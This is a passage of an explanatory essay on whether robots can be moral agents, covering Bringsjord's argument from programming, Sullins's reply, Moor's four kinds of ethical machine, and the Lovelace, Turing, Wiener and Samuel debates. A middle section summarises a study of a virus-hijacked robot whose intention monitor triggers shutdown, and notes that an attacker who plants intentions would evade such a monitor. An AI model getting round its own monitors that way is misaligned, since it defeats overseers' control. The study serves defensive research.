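# Can robots be moral agents? Bringsjord's argument from programming and Sullins's reply

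## What a moral agent is, and how the dispute about robots arose

Philosophers disagree about whether a robot can do wrong. Suppose a care robot withholds a drug and a patient comes to harm. Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, holds that the robot itself can never have done wrong, because a robot does only what people programmed it to do. John Sullins, a philosopher at Sonoma State University, replies that upbringing and culture also shape human beings from outside, and that under certain conditions a robot would be a moral agent, just as a human nurse is.

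Sullins and Bringsjord both considered robots working in hospitals. In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, Sullins (2006) asked whether a nurse's duties and rights carry over when a robot does the nursing. He saw three possible answers. People who think they carry over may be misled by a humanoid shape or clever programming. The situation may be partly moral, with the robot lacking something that a full moral agent has. Or the robot's moral role may be real, which is the answer he defends. Bringsjord's lecture slides, *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* (2006), describe an imagined intensive-care unit in 2020 where two robots look after two patients, one on life support and the other stable but badly in need of an expensive pain medicine. The robots can end the life support and delay the medicine, and Bringsjord asked how people could make sure that they never do either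 wrongly.

### Moral agents, moral patients and persons

A moral agent is a being whose acts can be morally right or wrong and whom others can hold responsible for them. The term does not imply praise, since a murderer is a moral agent too. Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, defines moral agents as those who are "properly held accountable" for their behaviour. The word "properly" matters because people also get angry at things that are not responsible for what they do, such as printers and cars that will not start. Whether a robot is a moral agent therefore depends on whether blaming it would be fitting, not on how strongly people feel like blaming it.

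A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, connects agents with responsibilities and patients with rights, because harm to a patient matters. Torrance, in *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?*, draws much the same contrast between "moral producers" and "moral consumers". The person in the hospital bed is a moral patient, whether or not the robot is a moral agent.

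A falling rock that kills a hiker causes a death, but it performs no act that anyone could judge right or wrong, and nobody wrongs a rock by splitting it. People who call the rock "responsible" mean only that it caused the death. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, make a similar point about a kettle, which can burn a hand without acting in any meaningful sense. A care robot that topples onto a patient because a wheel broke does not act in that sense either.

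An infant is a moral patient, since anyone who hurts it for no reason wrongs it. But an infant who pokes a parent in the eye has done no wrong, because it cannot yet understand that there is a reason not to. Most infants grow into moral agents, but not at any particular age, so moral agency seems to come in degrees.

A dog, like the infant, seems to be a moral patient but not an agent. Müller puts simple animals in this category because they can feel pain but cannot make justified choices. Sullins is less sure. When a guide dog leads a blind person well, people praise both the trainer and the dog, and he suggests that a dog's own wants and desires might give it "some meagre moral responsibilities", though he grants that this is contentious. The dog interests him because breeders and trainers have shaped it for human purposes, which makes it a kind of technology, but it seems to be more than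 a tool. However, the example supports less than he needs, because he also offers a milder explanation of the praise, that anything which performs its function well shares in the value of what it helps to bring about. On that explanation, a good white cane would deserve the same sort of credit. With guard dogs, he assigns most of the praise or blame to the owners and handlers.

Companies are the hardest case. People blame a drug maker for hiding the results of a trial, and courts fine it, but a company feels nothing, and harm to it seems to matter only through the people who own it or work for it. If blame fits the company over and above its managers, then a moral agent need not be conscious. That would help Sullins, who compares machines working together to groups of people. If the group as a whole is autonomous, he would apply his questions about moral agency to the group. The comparison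 is limited, because a company, unlike a robot, acts through human beings who understand right and wrong.

A person, in the philosophical sense, is a being with the standing of a normal adult human. Legal personhood, which companies have, is different. Müller describes personhood as a deep notion that philosophers associate with free will and phenomenal consciousness, meaning felt experience, and says it is usually supposed to make a being a responsible agent. Sullins concedes that the robots of his day were not persons and were unlikely to become persons for some time, but he argues that they could still be moral agents, with rights as well as responsibilities. His argument fails if only persons can be moral agents, however well a robot behaves.

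### Two kinds of autonomy

Engineering autonomy means operating without direct control by a person at the time of acting, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it works out its own path across a floor. Personal autonomy means governing oneself by one's own values and reasons, as someone does when they resign from a well-paid job on principle. Müller treats engineering autonomy as a matter of degree, relative to human control. He adds that responsibility implies autonomy but not the reverse, so a system can have a good deal of engineering autonomy without raising any question of responsibility.

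Writers on robots define engineering autonomy in slightly different ways. Sullins requires only that no other agent or user directly control the machine. Formosa and Ryan adopt a more demanding definition from computer science, which also requires the machine to follow a complex algorithm in response to its environment. By their definition, a self-driving car that can handle many routes is autonomous, but a robot that follows one pre-set route is not, even if nobody is steering it.

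Remote-controlled robots, or telerobots, are not moral agents on either definition. Sullins's examples include the Predator drone, whose operator supplies the intelligence. He argues that because people make all the major decisions, they also do the moral reasoning, and the praise or blame belongs to the designers, programmers and users. A robot under remote control only temporarily is also not a moral agent during that time, according to Sullins. If a nurse at a screen had told the care robot to hold back the drug, Bringsjord and Sullins would agree that the robot was not a moral agent. They disagree about a robot whose own program selected the action when no operator was involved.

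Even then, Bringsjord and Sullins mean different things by autonomy. When Bringsjord says that a robot has no autonomous will, he means that it lacks something close to personal autonomy. Sullins claims only that robots have engineering autonomy, and he doubts that humans have radical autonomy. Both could accept that the care robot was running on its own that night. The open question is whether responsibility requires more than that.

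### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, classified machines by how much ethics is involved in the way they work. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), he credits the scheme to an article he published in 2006, and in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) he presents it again for general readers. His term "ethical agent" is much broader than "moral agent" as defined above.

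| Kind | What qualifies something as one | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its operation has good or bad consequences, intended or not | A digital watch that helps its owner keep appointments |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built ethical considerations, usually safety or security, into it | A cash machine that pays out the right amount |
| Explicit ethical agent | It identifies ethical information, applies general principles and works out what to do when they conflict | Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before acting |
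| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements across a wide variety of situations and has consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about something) and free will | A normal adult human |

The care robot could fit more than one of these categories, depending on how it works. If it withheld the drug because of a fixed dosage limit, it was an implicit ethical agent with a badly chosen safeguard. If it weighed the patient's pain against the danger of an overdose and got the balance wrong, it was an explicit ethical agent. In 2007 Moor still considered explicit ethical agents futuristic. Formosa and Ryan think engineers could already build a crude example, a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane before an unavoidable crash and swerves towards the smaller number to maximise total happiness.

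Bringsjord and Sullins disagree about whether only full ethical agents can be responsible. Bringsjord argues that robots lack free will, one of the defining features of a full ethical agent. Sullins denies that responsibility depends on free will, and he does not try to show that robots have it. On his view, a capable enough explicit ethical agent could already be a moral agent.

Moor's position lies between Bringsjord's and Sullins's. He sees no reason a robot would need free will to act ethically, just as a chess program needs none to play championship chess. But he also thinks that robots short of full ethical agency would have no rights, and that people would hold them only causally responsible and then repair them. Moor thus separates acting ethically from being morally responsible for wrongdoing, while Sullins's argument requires both.

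Explicit and full ethical agents differ more by some measures than by others. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in *How ethical is your ethical robot*, sees a "huge gulf" between them because he thinks a full ethical agent would almost certainly need intelligence close to the human level. Greater intelligence would not by itself supply the consciousness and free will in Moor's definition, though. Formosa and Ryan point out that an explicit ethical agent able to cope with almost any moral situation would be functionally equivalent to a full one. The two would behave alike, so no test of behaviour could settle whether the machine was responsible. Moor's scheme is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulators under the European Union's AI Act.

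### How the debate formed

The exchange grew out of a dispute about whether robots are dangerous. In 2000 *Wired* published Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn’t need us*. Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species.

In the autumn of 2005 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium on machine ethics. Anderson and Anderson, who helped organise it, describe it in *Robot Be Good* as the first international meeting on the subject. Until then, computer ethics had dealt mainly with issues such as hacking, privacy and software ownership. AAAI distinguished machine ethics from computer ethics as the study of how machines behave towards their users and other machines. The papers listed in AAAI (2005) include Moor's "The Nature and Importance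 of Machine Ethics" and "Ethical Robots: The Future Can Heed Us", an early version of the article in which Bringsjord answered Joy.

The final version of *Ethical robots* (Bringsjord, 2007) appeared online in March 2007 and in print in 2008. In it, Bringsjord argues that Joy's case for pessimism about AI and robotics fails, and that people should fear what some human beings may do with robots more than the robots themselves. The claim that a robot has no will of its own fits this conclusion well. Bringsjord illustrates the claim with PERI, a robot in his laboratory that either holds or drops a ball standing for the Earth. In his 2006 slides he nonetheless proposed controls on the conduct of robots. Human overseers would choose an ethical code and translate it into deontic logic, a formal language for what is permitted, forbidden and obligatory, and a robot would perform only those actions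 that it could prove to be permissible under the code.

Sullins's reply came out before the final version of the Bringsjord article it answers. The *International Review of Information Ethics* published Sullins's paper on 1 December 2006. The paper already contains the account of PERI and the whole reply to Bringsjord, whose article it lists as "2007" and "online". Sullins had presumably read an advance copy or the symposium version. *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (Asaro, 2006), published in the same issue, argued for a continuum from amoral robots to fully autonomous moral agents.

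Sullins's reply to Bringsjord dates from 2006, but a revised version of the paper also circulates, which makes the date easy to get wrong. In the revision, Sullins cites works from 2007 to 2009 and responds to the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who had complained that Sullins's view needlessly complicates the assignment of responsibility. The reply to Bringsjord is worded the same in both versions. Cambridge University Press reprinted the revised paper in 2011.

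Sullins sorted existing views on whether robots can be moral agents into four groups. Daniel Dennett argued in 1998 that no machine was yet a moral agent, but that one might become one if it had beliefs about its beliefs and desires about its desires. Bringsjord holds that no robot will ever be a moral agent, because none can have a will of its own. Joseph Emile Nadeau held that an action is free only if it rests on reasons the agent has fully thought out, so human beings are not moral agents and robots running on strict logic would be the first on Earth. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whose position Sullins builds on, leave free will and mental states aside. They count a system as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, adapts to them and keeps some independence from them, when viewed at a suitable level of abstraction (the set of features an observer attends to).

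## Bringsjord's argument that a robot does only what its program makes it do

Bringsjord made his case with PERI, a robot his laboratory had built to match human intelligence in various domains. The laboratory had only recently begun using PERI to study autonomy when he wrote his answer to Joy. He credited Bettina Schimanski, who did the robotics work, with helping him investigate robot free will on real machines. He described one demonstration in which PERI's program directly determines whether it drops a ball, and another in which PERI acts on the result of a logical proof.

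### The two PERI demonstrations

In the first demonstration, PERI holds a ball that stands for the Earth. Dropping the ball represents doing something morally bad, and holding on to it represents doing something good. Programmers write a program that ends in one of these two commands, and PERI runs it. As Sullins describes the demonstration, this human-written program entirely determines whether PERI drops the ball. If the programmers had written the other command, PERI would have carried it out just as reliably.

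In the second demonstration, PERI reaches its action by a kind of reasoning, which answers the objection that the first version is little more than a switch and that nobody expects a switch to have a will. PERI uses a theorem prover, a program that searches for a proof of a statement from a stock of premises. Simon, in *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots*, quotes Bringsjord's account of robotic free will, on which a robot's actions "correspond to those that are provably advisable". An action is provably advisable if the prover can deduce, from the knowledge stored in the robot, that the robot should do it. Bringsjord expressed that knowledge in the situation calculus, a logical notation for how actions change the world. For example, do(hold, S0) denotes the situation that results from holding the ball in the starting situation, S0.

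An invented example shows how such a proof could run:

1. Any action that leaves the Earth intact is advisable: ∀a ∀s [Intact(do(a, s)) → Advisable(a, s)].
2. Holding the ball now leaves the Earth intact: Intact(do(hold, S0)).
3. Therefore, holding the ball now is advisable: Advisable(hold, S0).

The programmers supply the first two lines, the prover derives the third, and PERI holds the ball. If the programmers replaced the first line with a rule that any action that destroys the Earth is advisable, and the second with a statement that dropping the ball destroys the Earth, the same prover would derive, just as validly, that dropping the ball is advisable. The proof guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the premises the programmers chose.

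Simon takes the second demonstration to show that robotic free will is impossible, because human beings built the prover whose instructions PERI follows. The quoted words look more like a definition of robotic free will, which a robot satisfies by acting on its prover's conclusions. Bringsjord could then grant that PERI has a limited freedom to act on what it has deduced, and still deny that it has a will of its own. This reading strengthens his argument by extending it to robots that reason as well as robots that follow a fixed command.

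### The argument in numbered steps

The argument from programming can be set out as follows:

1. Everything a robot does results from its program, applied to the information it receives, or from a random element in that program.
2. People write the program, including the rules of any theorem prover that the robot uses.
3. If a program that other people wrote determines what a robot does, the robot does not exercise a will of its own.
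4. If a random element determines what a robot does, the robot does not exercise a will of its own either.
5. Therefore, no robot ever exercises a will of its own.
6. Only a being with a will of its own can be a moral agent.
7. Therefore, no robot can ever be a moral agent.

The fourth premise rests on Sullins's report of the article. According to him, Bringsjord argues that PERI could surprise its programmers only if they added a random factor, and that the random factor, not PERI, would then determine the action. Suppose the programmers make PERI drop the ball whenever a random number generator produces a six. Nobody can predict when PERI will drop the ball, but the generator gives PERI no choice that it lacked before, so the drop is not PERI's own act. Simon, who takes this step from Sullins, adds that including the random factor was also the programmers' decision.

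The claim about surprise is doubtful, but the argument does not need it. A prover that works from thousands of premises may derive something that none of its programmers foresaw, even without a random element. Bringsjord had helped devise the Lovelace Test, which depends on whether a machine's designers can explain what it produces. The argument requires only that chance does not give a robot a will, and many philosophers accept the corresponding claim about human beings.

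The argument depends mostly on its third premise, and neither demonstration supports it. Watching PERI can persuade an onlooker that its program determined what it did and that people wrote the program. But someone who thinks a programmed robot could still have a will of its own would accept both points and would not be surprised by anything PERI did. The demonstrations also involve only one robot, while the conclusion covers every robot anyone will ever build. Bringsjord can reach it only from a general claim about what robots are, namely that each runs on a program people supplied.

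Sullins attacks the third and sixth premises. His parity reply to the third is that upbringing and culture also give human beings aims they did not choose. He rejects the sixth because he doubts that moral agency requires a will that is free in any deep sense. Rejecting the sixth premise would block the final conclusion on its own, even if Bringsjord were right about everything before it.

### What the argument was for

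Bringsjord was replying to Joy's prediction of danger. Joy traced his unease to meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a technology conference in the autumn of 1998. In his essay, Joy quoted a long passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the American mail bomber known as the Unabomber. Bringsjord reprinted the passage in full and called its argument fallacious.

In the passage, Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than human beings. He concludes that the future is bleak whether people let the machines make all their own decisions or keep control of them. If the machines decide, nobody can guess how they will behave, and the human race is at their mercy. If people keep control, a tiny elite will run the large systems and the rest of humanity will become superfluous.

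The argument from programming bears on the first half of this dilemma. If a robot does only what its program makes it do, then it is misleading to say that machines make their own decisions, because those decisions come from the people who wrote the programs. A machine with no will of its own also cannot turn against its makers out of malice or ambition. The second half is closer to what Bringsjord believed, since he feared that people would misuse machines, as an elite would if it used them to control everyone else.

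However, the passage does not depend on robots having wills. Kaczynski expressly denied predicting that machines would seize power. He thought that people might drift into dependence on them, accepting one machine-made decision after another because the results were better, until switching the machines off would amount to suicide. A society could become dependent in this way on machines that did exactly what their programs made them do. To answer this fear, Bringsjord would have to show that people can keep control of such machines and will choose to do so, and the machines' lack of a will does not establish either point.

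In his own summary of the article, Bringsjord rejected Joy's pessimism without mentioning free will or moral agency. Sullins attributes a much stronger conclusion to him, that robots cannot become moral agents now or in the future. Simon also reads the article as denying that robots are moral agents.

Bringsjord's conclusions about moral agency and about Joy don't follow from each other. A robot that is incapable of moral agency could still kill many people, as a badly designed dam can. Robots could also become moral agents and behave better than most people, in which case Bringsjord would be wrong about moral agency but still right that Joy is mistaken, though for a reason he rejects. He also allowed that people could do first-rate thinking while assuming that human-level robots will eventually arrive, and cited the work of Moor and Torrance as examples.

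### Why Bringsjord thinks people are different from robots

The argument from programming does not explain why humans have wills of their own. If a human mind were a program running on a brain, written by evolution and upbringing, the third premise would cast doubt on whether humans have wills of their own too. Bringsjord could reply that evolution is not a person and does not write programs on purpose. He could also draw on his wider work, where he takes the more radical position that persons are not computers.

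Bringsjord had defended this view in his 1992 book *What Robots Can and Can't Be*. In *Precis of What Robots Can and Can't Be*, he explains that much of the defence consists in refuting the claim that persons are automata. The refutation draws on free will, introspection and the work of Kurt Gödel and John Searle, among other things. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. Some philosophers infer that human mathematicians, who can see that such statements are true, are not formal systems. Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols, without understanding a word, and concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Both inferences are controversial.

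In *Superminds*, a 2003 book written with Michael Zenzen, Bringsjord went further. Its subtitle refers to people who "harness hypercomputation", which is information processing that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can carry out. For example, no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Nor can any program determine, for every set of premises in first-order logic, whether a given conclusion follows. A computer can search for a proof and will eventually find one if it exists, but if there is none, the search may never end.

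Bringsjord's 2006 slides connect this limit with morality. Under the heading "Beyond Reach of Turing Machines", he set ethical reasoning apart from chess, swimming, flying and locomotion. A diagram from *Superminds* puts persons beyond the Turing limit and refers to phenomena that no third-person scheme can express. The mathematics does not establish these claims, because it shows only that no computer can solve every problem of a certain kind. To show that people are more than computers, Bringsjord would also need evidence that people can solve problems of this kind that no computer could, and people often fail at difficult proofs.

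Bringsjord also argued from felt experience. He wrote that Joy shared the roboticist Hans Moravec's assumption that human persons are ultimately software that could be attached to one body or another. Bringsjord asked his readers whether they would agree to have their minds downloaded. He thought no one could reassure them without first reducing what it feels like to be them to a third-person description, which many people have held to be impossible. In his opinion, researchers had got nowhere in trying to understand consciousness in machine terms. If he is right, a robot lacks felt experience as well as a will.

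The answer to Joy also contains a short argument, which Bringsjord called "Argument No. 4", against computationalism, the view that minds are computers. The first premise is that if computationalism is true, the world's best researchers, working together, should manage to build computers that think as well as people within n years of 1950. The second is that n years have passed without success. The conclusion is that computationalism is false. Bringsjord had asked many believers in computationalism how many years of failure would shake their confidence, and none had given him a number. He thought 50 was enough, especially since nobody had built a machine that could converse at the level of "a sharp toddler".

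The toddler comparison is out of date, because chatbots now hold complex conversations on a wide range of subjects, well beyond what any toddler can do. With n fixed at 50, the second premise is about the year 2000, so later engineering cannot make it false. Recent progress does count against the first premise. Much of the improvement in conversation came more than 70 years after 1950, so failure by 2000 looks like weak evidence that the project could never succeed.

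A defender could say that present systems still lack the full cognitive power of human beings and choose a larger n. But they would need a reason for the new number, or the deadline could move every time it passed. The first premise also combines computationalism, which is a claim about what minds are, with a separate prediction about engineering. Computationalism could be true even if engineers had slow hardware or pursued the wrong methods for a century. Complete success in engineering would not prove it either, because a machine might match human performance by processes quite unlike those in a human mind.

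Bringsjord said that his case against Joy did not depend on this argument, and neither did his general view of people and machines. According to a speaker's biography published under the heading *Abstract Christioph Bartneck*, he claims to have deduced by "armchair" reasoning that the human mind will "forever be superior" to such machines. Because this conclusion rests on deduction rather than a forecast about the speed of progress, better chatbots do not directly refute it. Its support has to come from the arguments about free will, computability and consciousness.

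### Robots that act only on proof

Bringsjord did not believe that robots have wills, but he still worried about how they would behave. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) asked how people could know in advance that robots in hospitals and on battlefields would behave correctly. They cited Joy as someone who thinks that people cannot know this. They proposed the scheme from Bringsjord's slides, in which a robot may do only what it can prove permissible under a code that people have chosen. The scheme resembles the second PERI demonstration, with moral permission in place of advisability.

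The method begins with the code, which human overseers may base on any ethical theory or a combination of several. For example, they could weigh good and bad consequences when setting doses of painkillers but apply strict prohibitions to mercy killing. Logicians then translate the code into deontic logic. They add general truths about things like time and events, and facts about the robot's surroundings, such as the hospital's floor plan. The prover works from all of these.

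Bringsjord and colleagues wanted to prove that the robots take only permissible actions, and that they perform every relevant action that is obligatory for them, subject to ties and conflicts. If the code classifies withholding pain medicine in a certain context as impermissible, no robot governed by the code will withhold it in that context. The second condition matters because a robot that did nothing might let its patients suffer without ever breaking a prohibition. An account of this research by his laboratory, the RAIR Lab, describes a conflict in which a robot is obligated to help all injured soldiers but finds two of them and has only one health pack. The robot should not freeze and help neither.

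The main reason for using proofs is trust. Engineers usually test software on many cases and approve it if it does well. But software that succeeds in a thousand trials can still fail disastrously in the next, whereas the conclusion of a valid proof must be true if its premises are. Bringsjord wrote more bluntly in his slides that "enumerative induction will get us killed" and that logic is "our only hope". The paper is milder and allows that a method not based on logic might succeed.

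However, a proof is only as reliable as its premises. Suppose the care robot's records wrongly show that a nurse gave the patient a full dose an hour ago. The robot could then prove that it must withhold the medicine, and it would be following a good code perfectly. It could also follow a bad code perfectly. The method protects patients against a robot that departs from its instructions, but much less against mistakes by the people who write the instructions or enter the facts.

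The plan fits the argument from programming closely. A robot of this kind needs no will of its own to behave well, and its overseers keep the right to decide what counts as good behaviour. Bringsjord also required an interactive system through which the robot's software can consult people, because "machines are such dim reasoners". A person takes over when the software cannot determine whether an action is permissible.

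### Self-awareness and the hijacked robot

In their 2015 paper *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, Bello, Licato and Bringsjord treat robot freedom quite differently. They begin with the familiar difficulty that a robot's behaviour is presumably the product of its programming and its environment, which makes it hard to see how it could choose freely. They leave open whether it can, because they doubt that answering this metaphysical question would much affect whether people will ever treat robots as freely choosing agents, or whether robots will ever conceive of themselves that way. They point out that human beings developed their moral practices without agreeing about free will.

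Bello and colleagues cite research by Andrew Monroe and others on what people ordinarily count as a free act. It found that people judge a choice to be freer when it agrees with the agent's desires, seems intentional and is not made under constraint. The same features predict whether people will blame the agent. Since people usually call an act intentional only if the agent knew what they were doing, Bello and colleagues infer that free choice also involves self-consciousness.

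They illustrate the kind of self-consciousness they mean with a story by the philosopher John Perry. Perry follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket, thinking some shopper with a torn bag is making a mess. Then he realises he is the shopper. He had been thinking about himself all along, but only the thought "I am making a mess" leads him to stop and deal with the bag. A robot could have a similar problem if it represented itself only from outside, as one machine among others.

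Self-control is the other requirement. Bello and colleagues discuss Parks, a Canadian who drove across town and killed someone while apparently asleep. The courts acquitted him of murder. Bello and colleagues follow the philosopher Neil Levy, who argues that consciousness makes information available throughout the mind. A sleepwalker can carry out complicated behaviour using stored routines, but cannot stop it or check it against their own beliefs and values.

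The simulation applies these ideas to a robot with an obligation to help injured comrades. The robot knows that helping relieves injury and assault causes it. An attacker has infected it with a virus that stays inactive until the robot identifies a wounded comrade and forms an intention to help. The virus then takes over the part of the robot that produces actions and forces the robot to assault the comrade. The robot can either hand the comrade a medical kit or push them over a ledge into a pit of lava.

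Bello and colleagues ran through three cases:

| Case | What the robot has | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking without self-control | No rule about which actions are its own, and no way to stop itself | The virus blocks the intention to help, and the robot assaults the comrade |
| Hijacking with self-control | A rule for recognising its own actions, a monitor and an emergency power-off | The robot detects an action with no matching intention and shuts itself down |
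| Self-control without hijacking | The same rule, monitor and power-off | The robot helps the comrade and classes the help as its own action |

The first case also produces a contradiction. The robot uses a simple rule to work out intentions: if an agent does something knowing its effects, the agent intended it. When the virus forces the robot to attack, the robot observes the attack and knows that assault injures people, so it concludes that it intended to do harm. But it also has its original intention to help. It cannot distinguish its own acts from those the virus performs with its body.

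The extra rule in the other two cases provides that difference. A result counts as the robot's own doing if the robot formed a first-person intention to act, perceives itself acting as it intended, and knows of no other event that would have caused the result. The monitor compares each action with the robot's intentions. When the virus starts the assault, the monitor finds an intention to help and none to attack, and the robot switches itself off before it can do further harm.

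This self-control is modest, since the robot prevents the assault but the comrade still gets no help. The virus also attacks only the machinery that turns intentions into actions, not the monitor or the intentions themselves. A more thorough attacker could plant an intention to harm, and the monitor would then detect no mismatch between intention and action. Manipulation arguments concern cases like this, and philosophers disagree about whether an agent is responsible for intentions that someone else deliberately gave it.

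Bello and colleagues call their results relatively minor. The simulation shows that a logical system can represent the difference between "this body is attacking" and "I am attacking" and use it to stop an action, but not that the robot has any experience of itself. They also say that a fuller account would have to cover whether an agent could have done otherwise and how it responds to reasons of different strengths.

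In other work from the laboratory, Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues argue that self-consciousness seems indispensable for moral competence, because a morally competent being knows what it ought to do itself. They say a mouse cannot tell itself that it ought to share its cheese even if its brother refuses to. They refer to an earlier robot, Cogito, that passed a version of the mirror test, in which researchers check whether an animal recognises its own reflection. A program can pass such a test by drawing the right inference about a mark on the robot's body, so passing it doesn't require an inner life.

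The 2015 paper does not withdraw the argument from programming. By that argument, the hijacked robot still has no will of its own after its upgrade, because people gave it the obligation to help, the rule about ownership and the power-off. Bringsjord could consistently hold that robots will one day have working equivalents of self-awareness and self-control, and that people will treat them as free even though they will not really be free. But Bello and colleagues also discuss what robots would need to become "truly participatory members of our moral community". They present self-awareness and self-control as necessary for membership but not sufficient. Even so, it would be strange to list requirements if having a program already disqualified every robot.

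## What "programmed" means when a machine learns

Bringsjord's argument starts from the claim that a robot does only what its program makes it do. The claim looks obvious for PERI, whose programmers wrote either its command or the premises of its proof. It is less obvious for a robot that learns, since nobody typed in the behaviour it ends up with. Whether learning damages the argument depends on what "it does only what it is programmed to do" means. People use the sentence to make at least three claims:

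- The code reading: the machine executes its code.
- The intention reading: the machine does only what its programmers intended or foresaw.
- The origin reading: everything the machine does traces back to choices that other people made.

An ordinary bug shows how these readings differ. Suppose a programmer at a bank types a plus sign in place of a minus sign, and the bank's computer adds every fee to the customer's balance instead of subtracting it. The computer executed its code exactly. Nobody intended or foresaw the extra money, so the intention reading is false of this computer. But the extra money still traces back to the people who wrote the faulty line and put it to use.

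### Lovelace's note and Turing's reply

The idea that machines do only what people tell them is older than electronic computers. In 1843, Ada Lovelace published *Notes by the Translator*, a commentary on an article by the engineer Luigi Menabrea about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. In Note G, reprinted in *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she warned against exaggerating the engine's powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

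Her wording fits the intention reading best, because someone who knows how to order a calculation already has that calculation in mind. She added that the engine could follow a mathematical analysis but could not anticipate new truths. Libarynth's *the analytical engine* quotes a longer passage in which she expected the engine to influence science indirectly. Mathematicians who rearranged their formulas to suit it would see their subject in a new light, but the insight would be theirs. She was describing one engine, however, not every machine people might build later.

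Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called this "Lady Lovelace's objection". As *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) points out, he also restated it as the claim that a machine can never "take us by surprise". Turing replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked something out carelessly. He thought the objection wrongly assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. For example, someone can know all the rules of chess and still not know who wins from a given position.

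This reply works against the intention reading, since programmers cannot have foreseen what surprises them. It doesn't work against the origin reading, because a surprising result may still come entirely from what people put in. Turing expected his critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act of his own and that the machine deserved no credit for it. He also gave a brief version of Sullins's parity reply when he asked who could be certain that their own original work had not simply grown from a seed planted by teaching.

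Turing's fuller answer was to build machines that learn. He suggested that engineers build something like a child's mind and educate it, partly through rewards and punishments, rather than try to program an adult mind directly. The machine's teacher would often know very little about what was happening inside it. He compared an ordinary machine to a piano string, which sounds when a hammer strikes it and then falls silent. He wondered whether some minds and machines might respond to an idea more like an atomic pile above a critical size, in which one neutron from outside can set off a disturbance that keeps growing.

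Turing did not think every kind of learning would count. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) quotes his warning that a teacher could easily arrange the experiences in a machine's "education" to build its structure into a form the teacher had already intended. He called this a gross form of cheating, almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. Learning therefore makes the intention reading false only when the trainers have not settled the result in advance. If engineers train a care robot until it reproduces the nurses' existing timetable, the robot has learned the timetable, but it still does what they intended, just as if they had typed it in.

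### Wiener and Samuel on a program that beat its programmer

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, soon gave an example of learning whose result was not fixed in advance. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, he reported that a computer could learn to play checkers (draughts) better than the person who wrote its program after only 8 or 10 hours of play. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete, partly redundant list of features that people thought were relevant to the game. At the start, the program contained no information about how much each feature mattered, or even whether it was good or bad for the player.

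In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, used machines like this as evidence against the popular saying that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it". The simplest game-playing machines score each possible move with fixed weights, and an opponent can learn to exploit their habits. A learning machine stops from time to time to examine the record of past games, works out which weights would have corresponded best to the games that were won, and then plays on with those. Programmers still decide which features the machine can consider, but Wiener argued that these machines show originality in their tactics and even in the weights behind their strategy.

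He conceded that people may in principle be able to understand every element of any machine's behaviour eventually, which matters for the argument from programming. But that could take years or generations, while the machine acts in seconds, so the understanding may come too late to prevent harm.

Wiener also described a failure that does not involve learning. If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, the owner may go bankrupt from making bottles that can't be sold before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener imagined a worse outcome with a learning machine that prepares for nuclear war by playing war games. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points and destroys the nation. Samuel's program found unforeseen ways to reach a goal that Samuel wanted, whereas the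 factory was programmed with a goal that its owner stated but did not want. Both are counterexamples to the intention reading, but in each case the goal came from a person.

Samuel replied in *Science* four months later. In the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what people put into it comes out. He says any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified.

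The second half of that sentence weakens the first considerably. Suppose the checkers program gives up a piece to trap an opponent's king, a manoeuvre Samuel had never thought of. He could call the aim of trapping the king subsidiary, because it follows by his rules from the aim of winning, which he did specify. But then the claim that the machine's intentions are the programmer's means only that they came from something the programmer had, not that the programmer had them. Samuel has moved from the intention reading to the origin reading, and he has good reason to, because his own program outplayed him using weights he did not know.

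Wiener and Samuel therefore disagreed less than it seemed. Wiener denied that programmers foresee or fully control what a learning machine does, and Samuel could hardly dispute that. Samuel held that everything in the machine comes from people, and the checkers example does not refute him. But Samuel still objected to the 1960 article much later. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he praised another of Wiener's papers as level-headed, unlike the later ones, and complained of Wiener's "obsession" with the dangers of automation.

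Samuel ended by writing that anyone who disagreed with him had to either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines. Bringsjord would welcome this choice because he thinks people are not machines. But many philosophers would reject it because they think a person could have a real will even if earlier causes fixed every human action.

### Two care robots with the same code

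An invented example makes the difference between the readings easier to see. Two care robots, identical in every part, go to live with two patients. Each patient takes a tablet every afternoon, and at that time the robot can either remind the patient or wait. The robot stores a value for each action, and both values start at 0. After it tries an action, it updates the value for that action by a rule its designers wrote:

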